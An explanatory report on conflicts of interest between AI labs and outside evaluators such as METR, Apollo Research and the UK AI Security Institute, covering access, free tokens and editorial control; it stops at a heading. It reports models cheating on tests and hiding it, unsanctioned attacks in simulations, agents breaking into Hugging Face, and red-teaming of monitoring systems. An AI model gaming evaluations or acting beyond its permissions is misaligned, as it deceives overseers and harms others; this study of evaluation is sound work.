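# Conflicts of Interest Between AI Labs and Their Outside Evaluators

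## Who tests AI models from outside, and what each side wants

Outside evaluators are organisations that test AI models, or review safety claims about them, but don't belong to the labs (companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that develop the most capable models). Governments and the public look to evaluators for a judgement that does not come from the company selling the model. But an evaluator works largely with what the lab gives it: permission to use an unreleased model, information about how the model behaved inside the company, and often a large amount of free use. An evaluator that needs these things has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. It is harder to establish whether that reason ever changes what the evaluator reports.

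Labs also test their own models. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no uniform set of rules governs that work and that evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

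### From the agreement to the published report

In an evaluation, researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for, and some examine the lab's safety procedures rather than the model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the procedure from the lab's side. Outside assessors first sign a non-disclosure agreement, and their work then takes one of three forms. In an independent evaluation, they apply their own methods. In a methodology review, they examine the lab's tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because the key test involved retraining the model for harmful purposes,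 which takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the labs have. In expert probing, specialists try out scenarios from their own field and score how much the model helped.

Evaluators also need model access, meaning permission and the technical means to use the model. They often need more access than the public will get, because safeguards in the released version can hide the model's capabilities. One of the best-known evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI also sent a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

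Testing has to fit into the time before a model's release. The British government's AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025. The lightest tier was a batch of automated tests that took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A surprising result triggered a second tier, which involved more manual work and also took one to two weeks. In the deepest tier, which could last several weeks, experts probed the model by hand and the institute sometimes studied how much the model helped human users. Because the release date was often close, the institute designed its experiments and drafted the structure of its report before it received the model.

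Evaluators also handle confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). When it tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which lab the model belongs to, and they refer to the model by a codename.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time, but it got no estimate it considered robust. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still concluded that the model's software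 and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the lab whose model it was assessing.

The lab usually reads the evaluator's draft before publication. OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings may then appear in the evaluator's own report, in the system card that the lab issues with a new model, or in both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes the evaluations that preceded the model's release. Readers who see only the system card are reading the lab's summary of what the outsiders found. The lab also decides how to respond to the findings, and can add safeguards, fix a fault and test again, postpone the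 release, or go ahead.

Some outside work is not tied to a particular release. METR reviews sections of Anthropic's published risk reports. In March 2026 it also reported that one of its staff, embedded at Anthropic as an evaluator, had spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents.

### Five kinds of evaluator

METR is a nonprofit funded mostly by donations. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the labs. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and labs normally charge by the token. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

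Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), charges for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the organization generally asks for fair market value and accepts no work where payment depends on the outcome. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. It began under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand for evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. The announcement names its investors but doesn't give its income. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. A separate team is building tools to monitor AI agents, intended first for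 companies at the forefront of developing or using them. Apollo could therefore evaluate a lab's models and also sell that lab software.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has £66 million a year in public money and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release. In September 2026 it published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute's weakness is that it needs the labs' consent to test a model before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the British system remained voluntary, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out legislation.

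Epoch AI makes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring method, so that people can compare models on the same work. It runs some of these tests itself and gathers results from other reputable sources. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. The largest it lists is $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including work with OpenAI to develop its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

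Arena, formerly LMArena, is a commercial leaderboard. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena ranks the models by these votes. It started as a research project at UC Berkeley and became a company in 2025. By June 2026 it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from selling detailed performance analysis to labs and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The same labs routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch a model.

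### What labs want and what evaluators want

A lab invites outside testers because it wants to find dangerous flaws before its customers or attackers do, and its own staff may share the same blind spots. It also wants credibility, which it cannot supply for itself. OpenAI gives both reasons, saying that outside tests protect against "self-confirmation" and foster trust. But a lab also wants to release its model on schedule and keep its methods from competitors. Secrecy has become more valuable now that the labs may list on the stock market at valuations around a trillion dollars. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that labs fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to a rival.

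An evaluator first needs access to the models, because it can't test them otherwise. It wants its results to be accurate and to influence what labs and governments do. It also needs income, from donors, customers or the state, and a reputation for fairness. That reputation is a commercial asset for a company like Arena, whose founders wrote that neutrality and community trust would always be essential to the success of the business.

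These wishes overlap a good deal. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards a month before release, the lab can fix the weakness and the evaluator can point to a result that mattered. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute says such work is meant to inform government and help labs strengthen their systems. Confidentiality can also serve both sides, because a lab will share more technical detail with evaluators who can keep it confidential. For this reason, METR defends labs' right to check reports for trade secrets.

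Labs and evaluators come into conflict when a finding is unwelcome or slow to arrive. More weeks of testing improve accuracy but may delay the launch. Evaluators gain influence by publishing, but a lab may regard the details readers need to judge a risk as intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions. A lab also has a long-term interest in strict evaluators, because it gains little from the approval of one that approves everything, but at launch it has an interest in a mild report.

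Labs have more bargaining power than evaluators. A lab that falls out with one evaluator can work with another, but only a handful of labs can give evaluators access to the most advanced models.

### Conflict of interest and three kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator's primary interest is to get the answer right, which is what its readers count on. The secondary interest might be next year's contract or access. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add the hope of a later job and shares in the lab, which evaluators who once worked there may be unable to sell for some time. Investments can also create a more diffuse interest. Epoch AI, for example, holds some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified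 portfolio.

An evaluator's independence from a lab has at least three parts. An evaluator is financially independent if it doesn't rely on the lab it assesses for money, or for goods it would otherwise have to buy. It is operationally independent if it can choose its methods and do its work without depending on the lab's continued goodwill. It is editorially independent if it can decide what to conclude and publish without the lab's approval.

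An evaluator can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose an invented charity, Fairlight, tests whether models can help with cyberattacks. A foundation pays its staff and it buys its tokens at list price, so it doesn't depend on the lab for money. But to test a model before release, it signs a contract that gives the lab final approval over anything that draws on non-public information. Fairlight discovers that the model can break into a common type of server once someone changes an internal setting. The lab calls the setting a trade secret and removes the finding. Fairlight has full financial independence but no editorial independence. Its operational independence is also weak, because although it chose its own methods, the lab can offer the next model to another evaluator if Fairlight protests loudly. If the lab instead paid Fairlight a large fee and had no power over the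 text, Fairlight would have editorial independence but not financial independence.

METR's real arrangements are similarly mixed. It took no fee for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The labs had no right to approve the public report, which was a clear gain in editorial independence. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the labs had influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller judgement calls, such as how hard to push back on redactions.

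Saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their position and does not accuse them of anything. Showing that an evaluator was lenient takes evidence about the findings themselves, since a contract can only show that it had a reason to be. UKRI, the British public body that funds research, tells its grant assessors that a conflict "does not imply wrongdoing", but that they must disclose it and then remove or manage it. In the same guidance, UKRI warns that even the perception of a conflict can damage the organisation's reputation.

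Appearances matter more in AI evaluation than in much other research, because readers can seldom check the work. They cannot repeat a test on a model that is not yet public or read the confidential documents behind a conclusion. The results also leave room for judgement, as the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Readers can examine the evaluator's situation, however, and if it looks compromised, they may discount even a sound report. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, and took the discovery of these faults as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse ones. The same account opens with a note that OpenAI had to approve it. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, which may well be true, but outside readers cannot confirm it.

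## Free models and tokens, and the dependence they create

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still receive use of the model under test, free tokens for other research and engineering, early access to unreleased models, and non-public data. These create different degrees of dependence, mainly because an evaluator could buy some of them but not others.

### What an evaluator could buy

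Once a lab has released a model, evaluators can pay to use it like anyone else, but they often need special versions that labs provide only by permission. METR (2026), in an account of two security incidents, sorts its access keys by sensitivity. It places keys for public models in a low category. It places keys for unreleased models in a higher one, along with keys that reveal a model's hidden chain of thought or give access to a model without its usual safeguards.

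METR usually evaluates models with the developer's permission. Its list of model evaluations goes back to March 2023, and 12 of the 15 entries are labeled "Partnership". The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR says it occasionally tests models on its own after their release, so it could do this with an American lab's public model, but the list includes no such test.

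Free tokens for other work are the easiest gift to replace. An evaluator's staff use them to write software, analyse data and try out new tests, and could instead buy tokens at list price or use another company's model. Donors sometimes pay for this. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 under the heading "Compute budget". Epoch AI doesn't itemise the grant, which may cover rented computers as well as tokens.

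Early access is different because labs don't sell it. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). An evaluator without a partnership can buy access after release, but by then the lab has already made the decision that the test could have informed. Waiting doesn't help if the lab only uses the model internally.

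Evaluators also cannot buy most non-public data, such as records of internal incidents or of how a lab's own staff use AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, gives an example from the joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether monitoring a model's chain of thought would catch bad behaviour. That depends partly on whether the model's design allows it to reason at length without writing anything down. METR relied on information about the models' architecture to conclude that their design does not allow this. The labs also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Outsiders could have run some of METR's experiments on public models, but they could not have obtained this information about internal ones.

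### METR's free tokens

METR takes no money from labs, but it uses their free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Only the evaluations require the supplying lab's own model. For engineering, an evaluator can use whichever model writes the best code, and free tokens save it money even when it isn't evaluating the lab that supplied them. METR has named six companies that have provided access and tokens: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

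METR doesn't put a dollar value on the tokens when it describes its funding. The best indication of their scale comes from a theft. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its access key, which worked for one developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

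METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice the theft. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume large volumes of tokens, and to the odd error messages that come with testing unreleased models. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. Because METR was not paying, there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and at the time there was no way to set a limit on such keys. The thief's $600,000 of usage is little direct evidence of how much METR itself consumed, but it shows that someone could use that much of METR's free allowance in three weeks, on a single key, before anyone intervened.

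Other organisations do put a value on such gifts. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports in its *Financial Transparency* that OpenAI donated access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex, with an estimated value of $120,000 in March 2026.

Suppose a lab's list price is $4 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $20 per million output tokens, which it writes. An evaluator gives the model 228 tasks and repeats each one six times, for a total of 1,368 runs. If each run uses 3 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, it costs $12 plus $6, or $18. The whole evaluation then costs about $24,600.

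Suppose the same evaluator has sixty staff, each using $200 of tokens a day for 230 working days a year. At the same prices, $200 would buy 25 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens, which is a lot for someone who writes reports but not for someone running several coding agents at once. Together, the staff would use about $2.8 million of tokens a year, enough for 112 such evaluations.

Even if longer tasks made an evaluation ten times as expensive, it would cost less than a tenth of the yearly bill for the evaluator's general AI use. A lab that covers all of an evaluator's AI use can therefore give far more than the evaluator needs to test that lab's models.

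### Free credits for other researchers

Labs also give tokens to thousands of researchers who have no formal role in evaluation. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports work on AI safety topics that the company considers high priority. A successful applicant normally receives $1,000 in credits for public models, and more in rare cases. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves the right to reject any of them and doesn't explain individual decisions.

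OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is similar, offering up to $1,000 in credits for a year, again for public models. It covers subjects such as misuse, fairness and the inner workings of models, and is aimed especially at researchers with little money. OpenAI staff judge whether a proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities", according to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Researchers who run out of credits must apply again and describe their progress.

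At the prices in the example above, $1,000 pays for about 55 runs, or nine of the 228 tasks. That is too little to fund a large evaluation or make an established organisation dependent. It could matter more to a student with no other budget, who might choose a topic on the lab's list because it comes with credits. The lab would then have influenced which topics researchers study without changing anyone's conclusions.

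Personal connections can get researchers permissions that free credits don't include. Researchers in Anthropic's programme get no exemption from its usage policy, even if they are trying to break a model's safeguards to report the weakness. But Anthropic tells researchers who already collaborate closely with one of its employees that the employee can start an internal process to approve an exemption. A researcher who wants to do this work therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with people inside the company. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays for such discoveries and doesn't require a collaborator.

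Some programmes are larger and have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic (2026) offers free credits through its AI for Science Program, particularly in biology and the life sciences. Grants were initially up to $20,000, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Under the programme's rules, Anthropic chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion". In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger programme, promising 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions free access to its leading models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). The programme starts with 10,000 users and is part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

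Most of these scientists will never judge an AI model. Some will later sit on advisory panels, review papers about AI or join evaluators, and by then they may have built their work around one company's product. This can create a conflict of interest even if nobody intends it. But the lab can hardly keep track of what so many recipients say about it, so a scientist who criticises it runs little risk of losing access as a result. An evaluator that deals with the lab every month runs a greater risk.

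Anthropic once offered outside evaluators money as well. In July 2024 it invited proposals for new evaluations and tools to build them, prioritizing areas such as cybersecurity, biological and nuclear risks, and models acting autonomously, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic launches an initiative to fund third-party AI evaluations* (2024). Epoch AI lists a small benchmark pilot with Anthropic in the same year but doesn't link it to the offer. By March 2026 Anthropic was offering safety researchers free credits but giving only a few testing partners access to unreleased models. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though the terms were still unsettled.

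### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given a rarer kind of gift by letting teams from METR, Stanford University and the University of Oxford study how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user was asking for, and a tool called Anthropic Insights had Claude answer each question for every conversation in a sample. The tool then grouped similar answers and counted them. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026 but never saw any of the conversations.

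The Stanford team studied how people divide work with AI and found that in over half of the conversations, users gave Claude a task with real consequences, such as one that would be hard to undo. The Oxford team studied how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. METR is using a sample from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to estimate how much time coding agents save. The sample covers a period before and after the release of a new model. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time, but these results rely on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked such estimates against known times from an earlier study and found a correlation.

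Public data would have been a poor replacement. Before the real runs, each team tested its questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users.

The publication terms were fairly generous. Anthropic's contractual right of review covered only users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the teams could publish what they liked, including results inconvenient for Anthropic. They had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first draft. Anthropic then asked for some corrections to how they had described its method, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on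 how people use Claude”* (2026).

Anthropic had more control over the earlier steps. It chose three groups it already had relationships with, helped them phrase their questions, ran every query on its own computers and paid for the runs. Its staff had the final say on which results to hand over. They withheld or edited 1.9% of the groups of answers for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and gave brief reasons. They also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading results. These shares are small, and Anthropic published the same data the teams received, but nobody outside the company can check the withheld results.

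During the pilot, METR was judging Anthropic's safety claims while receiving data for a separate study that it could not have done without the company. The partnerships began in February 2026. METR's *Updates* lists its reviews of two Anthropic risk reports, published in March and May, and the results of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. The pilot agreement left METR free to publish uncomfortable findings from the data but gave it no right to take part again. Anthropic is considering a larger programme and will decide whom to admit.

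### A simple model of dependence

These arrangements give an evaluator something to lose. Suppose it is about to publish a report that the lab will dislike. The expected cost of being critical is the added probability that the lab withdraws access, multiplied by the value of that access:

Expected cost = (p₁ − p₀) × V

Here p₁ is the probability of losing access after a critical report, and p₀ is the probability after a mild one. Only the difference between them matters, because a lab may end an arrangement for reasons unrelated to the findings. V is the value the evaluator would lose by having to switch to its best alternative.

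Fairlight, the invented charity from the previous section, now has sixty staff and accepts $2.8 million of free tokens a year from one lab. If it thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing them from 5% to 15%, the report has an expected cost of $280,000 a year.

Fairlight could lower that cost by taking tokens from several labs. With three equal suppliers, offending one would put only a third of its tokens at risk, and the expected cost would fall to about $93,000. The other two might also replace the lost tokens. This protection weakens if labs watch how an evaluator treats their competitors, because a harsh report on one could then make all three more cautious.

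Fairlight can also buy replacement tokens, so it never needs to lose more than their price. If nobody sold them, it would lose all the research that its staff do with them, which might be worth several times $2.8 million. Fairlight would probably spend less than the full price of replacing the tokens, because staff who see a price tend to drop their least useful experiments. If a donor promised in advance to replace any tokens that a lab withdrew, Fairlight would have almost nothing to fear from a withdrawal.

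Guaranteed terms reduce the probability instead. Suppose the lab signs a two-year contract to supply the tokens whatever Fairlight publishes, and Fairlight then lowers its estimate of the added risk from ten percentage points to two. The expected cost drops to $56,000. A legal duty to provide access could have a similar effect. Either guarantee has to cover the quality of access too, since a lab could keep the account open but answer questions slowly or lower the usage limit.

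Early access is harder to protect. An evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's next model can't get it elsewhere at any price, because only OpenAI can provide it. Early access to Anthropic's next model is no substitute, since testing that model wouldn't show whether OpenAI's is safe. If Fairlight's donors support it chiefly to test models before release, it might value early access at $10 million a year. The same ten-point increase in risk would then cost it an expected $1 million, and of the three remedies, only a guarantee would reduce that loss. The same is true of most non-public data.

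The probabilities are invented, and evaluators are unlikely to work out such sums. The model also leaves out the risk to the lab. Dropping an evaluator after a bad report may attract worse publicity than the report did, which should make the lab hesitate. Some arrangements reduce that deterrent. In the joint assessment of four labs, METR let any participant withdraw silently until that participant had approved the use of its non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit competitors, but it also meant that a lab could have left without the public learning of it.

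### The price of privileged access

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argues that this dependence can matter even if labs threaten no one. Without agreed standards for access, she told Reuters, labs could control what evaluators depend on, which would give them leverage over what evaluators report. Evaluators have "very privileged access", she said, but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". An evaluator that knows this may soften its wording before the lab asks for anything, leaving no threat or deleted passage for outsiders to find.

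Evaluators' own accounts support part of her argument. METR says that in the joint assessment it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR lists these choices among the effects of its need for strong working relationships, though a careful editor might cut a weak and marginal claim from any report.

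In a second case, METR and Redwood Research investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both organisations stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, Reuters reported in October 2026.

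That concern was partly for the public, which would learn less about the next incident if labs stopped inviting any investigators. An evaluator may therefore soften its report to protect its own future or to protect outside testing in general, and readers can't tell which because the text would be the same.

Chowdhury's argument is weaker on how likely labs are to retaliate. METR has kept its access after publishing unwelcome results. Its attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems found new vulnerabilities in March 2026, and in September it still published an early test of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI let METR and Redwood attack its monitoring system for three weeks, and METR published that work in October, after the two groups' report on the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that a critical report is far from certain to provoke retaliation. It does not show that the risk is zero, because the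 evaluators wrote the reports with their relationships to the labs in mind.

### Whether to accept free access

An evaluator could reduce its dependence by paying for everything it can buy. The most obvious objection is that donors' money would then go to the labs. In the example above, a charity would pay the companies it assesses $2.8 million a year for something they were willing to give away, and the money would buy no additional testing. The labs might well receive more than the gift had cost them, because the list price presumably exceeds the cost of running the model.

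How much this matters depends on the evaluator's budget. An organisation of METR's size could probably afford $2.8 million, which is about 4% of the $71 million in METR's latest funding update, although those commitments may cover several years. A university group with a few hundred thousand dollars would have to run smaller tests or stop if its readers expected it to pay.

Paying for tokens would also leave the main dependence in place. An evaluator that bought every token at list price would still need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records. Having the lab pay the evaluator wouldn't solve this either. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work, as in larger and better-established industries. A fee would help cover the cost of testing, but the evaluator could then lose income from the lab as well as access.

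An evaluator could go further and refuse early access too. It would then have nothing from the lab to protect, but it would learn less. METR credits the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access for the firmest result of the joint assessment. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. It says it could state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. If METR had refused access, it would have been more independent but had much less to report, and the labs could have invited a less careful evaluator instead.

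Evaluators have good reason to accept early access and non-public data, which they can't get any other way. They have less reason to accept free tokens for general engineering. An evaluator with enough money could use the model under test for free and buy the rest of its tokens. This would only modestly reduce the incentive to be lenient, since early access is worth more, but it would give readers one less reason to doubt the evaluator's findings. Bills can also help expose theft, and METR might have noticed the thief sooner if someone had been paying for the tokens.

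### The pull towards alarming results

An evaluator may also gain from a critical report. Alarming findings attract journalists, and many donors give to evaluators because they worry about AI. In the simple model, this gain must be subtracted from the expected cost. If a severe report would put $280,000 worth of tokens at risk but bring Fairlight $400,000 in new donations, Fairlight would have a financial reason to be too harsh. Refusing gifts from labs would strengthen this bias, because Fairlight would then depend even more on donors.

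METR's position has some of these features. Its Progress Report tells supporters how their money made the risk assessment possible, and highlights a *New York Times* profile of the organisation. This is ordinary fundraising, and it doesn't show that METR exaggerates. Some of the results METR advertises are not alarming. Its *Why donate?*, for example, cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

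The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different statements in the same report. Donors who worry about AI in general may reward grave predictions about the technology, while each lab cares most about what the report says about its own safeguards. An evaluator could therefore overstate the danger from the industry as a whole and still be too lenient with every company in it.

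## How the terms of access limit what can be found

An evaluator with no wish to please anyone can still publish a report that is too mild, because it can only report what its access lets it find. The lab sets most of the terms before there are any results: who does the testing, which version of the model they test, how long they have and which records they can see. Readers will find these limits harder to spot than a redaction, because an experiment that the evaluator had no time to run leaves no mark on the page.

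### The first outside evaluations

In 2023 the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. The team also couldn't train the model further on particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning. Both limits could have made the model look less capable than it was. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the team would need the final version and its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities.

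In a 2024 statement, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of it, so METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and the labs were not formally expected to use the results in deciding on release. METR wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access but did not yet have any.

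Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who followed the labs' safety practices, argued in the same year that labs hardly used outside evaluators. He wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety believed it routinely saw models before release. He initially knew of only one recent case in which a lab had shared an unreleased model with an evaluator. In that case, Google DeepMind gave the British institute what he considered minimal access. He later added a case he had overlooked, Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

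He also objected to treating red-teaming as a substitute for evaluation. In red-teaming, he said, invited specialists each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, while evaluators bring tests that may have taken them 10,000 hours to develop.

Labs have used outside evaluators more since then, and all but one of the partnerships on METR's list of evaluations date from August 2024 or later. But in June 2026 METR still warned that the public should not rely on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

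### What a negative result is worth

If a model breaks into a server during a fair test, the evaluator knows it can. If it fails, the evaluator can't conclude that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or another try. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance that an evaluator sees no success in n independent attempts is:

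(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, an evaluator has about a 55% chance of seeing no successes in 30 attempts, and about a 0.2% chance in 300. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true rate and has to infer it from the results. After 30 attempts with no successes, it can be 95% confident only that the model succeeds less than about 10% of the time. After 300, that limit falls to about 1%. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times.

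This calculation assumes that the test setup allows the model to succeed on every attempt. If the evaluator's software cuts the model off too early, a thousand attempts can fail for the same reason. Someone then has to read the records, find the fault and run the test again. A statement that an evaluator found no dangerous capability therefore means little without the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the time people spent on elicitation. Poor access usually reduces all of these, so evaluators with poor access usually underestimate what the model can do.

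### What the lab decides in advance

Labs choose who tests their models, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. A lab could pick a lenient evaluator, but even among strict evaluators the choice affects what is found, because each looks for the problems it knows best. A team of software specialists is unlikely to discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The main danger is that evaluators miss a risk, though an inexperienced team can also raise a false alarm by misreading a result.

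The lab also decides which version of the model the evaluator receives. If the lab keeps training the model after handing over a copy, the test may understate the released model's abilities, as may have happened with GPT-4. The test may also overstate or understate bad behaviour, because the lab may since have fixed a fault that the evaluator saw or introduced a new one.

A short testing period mostly leads evaluators to underestimate capability. Advanced agents can work for hours on one task, and evaluators need time to run such tasks, work out why the model failed and try again. But haste can also inflate a score, because evaluators may not have time to check successful runs for cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's.

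Labs also limit how many tokens an evaluator can use per minute, and sometimes in total. A low limit can make the model look weaker because the evaluator has to run fewer attempts, shorter attempts or fewer agents at once. This matters more for a test in which hundreds of agents work together than for a quiz with short answers.

Safeguards raise a different problem, because evaluators may want to know what the model can do or what the public can do with it. Leaving the safeguards on hides some of the model's abilities, but testing only without them may overestimate the danger from ordinary users, who won't have that version. Stein-Perlman suggested that labs either switch off each safeguard for the test or argue explicitly that it will hold against attackers. In 2024, Google let its outside testers turn down or switch off the safety filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

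Evaluators who can't read a model's chain of thought may misjudge its abilities because they can't tell whether it failed on purpose or succeeded by cheating. They may also miss signs that the model knows it is being tested. METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, observed that the model reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. Reading the chain of thought can still give evaluators false reassurance, because a model may not write down everything that affects its actions.

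Evaluators need internal records to answer some questions that no test of the finished model can settle. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that were critical to risk. An outsider could not establish that just by giving the model tasks. Without records of internal incidents, an evaluator is likely to underestimate risk because it won't know what has already gone wrong. It could also overestimate risk if it doesn't know about a safeguard that works.

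Anthropic has given METR a good deal of this material for reviews of its risk reports. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. For a later review, of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR tried to mark where such evidence had informed its conclusions, which helps readers see where they are relying on trust, but they still can't know whether the lab had other records that supported the opposite conclusion.

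### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

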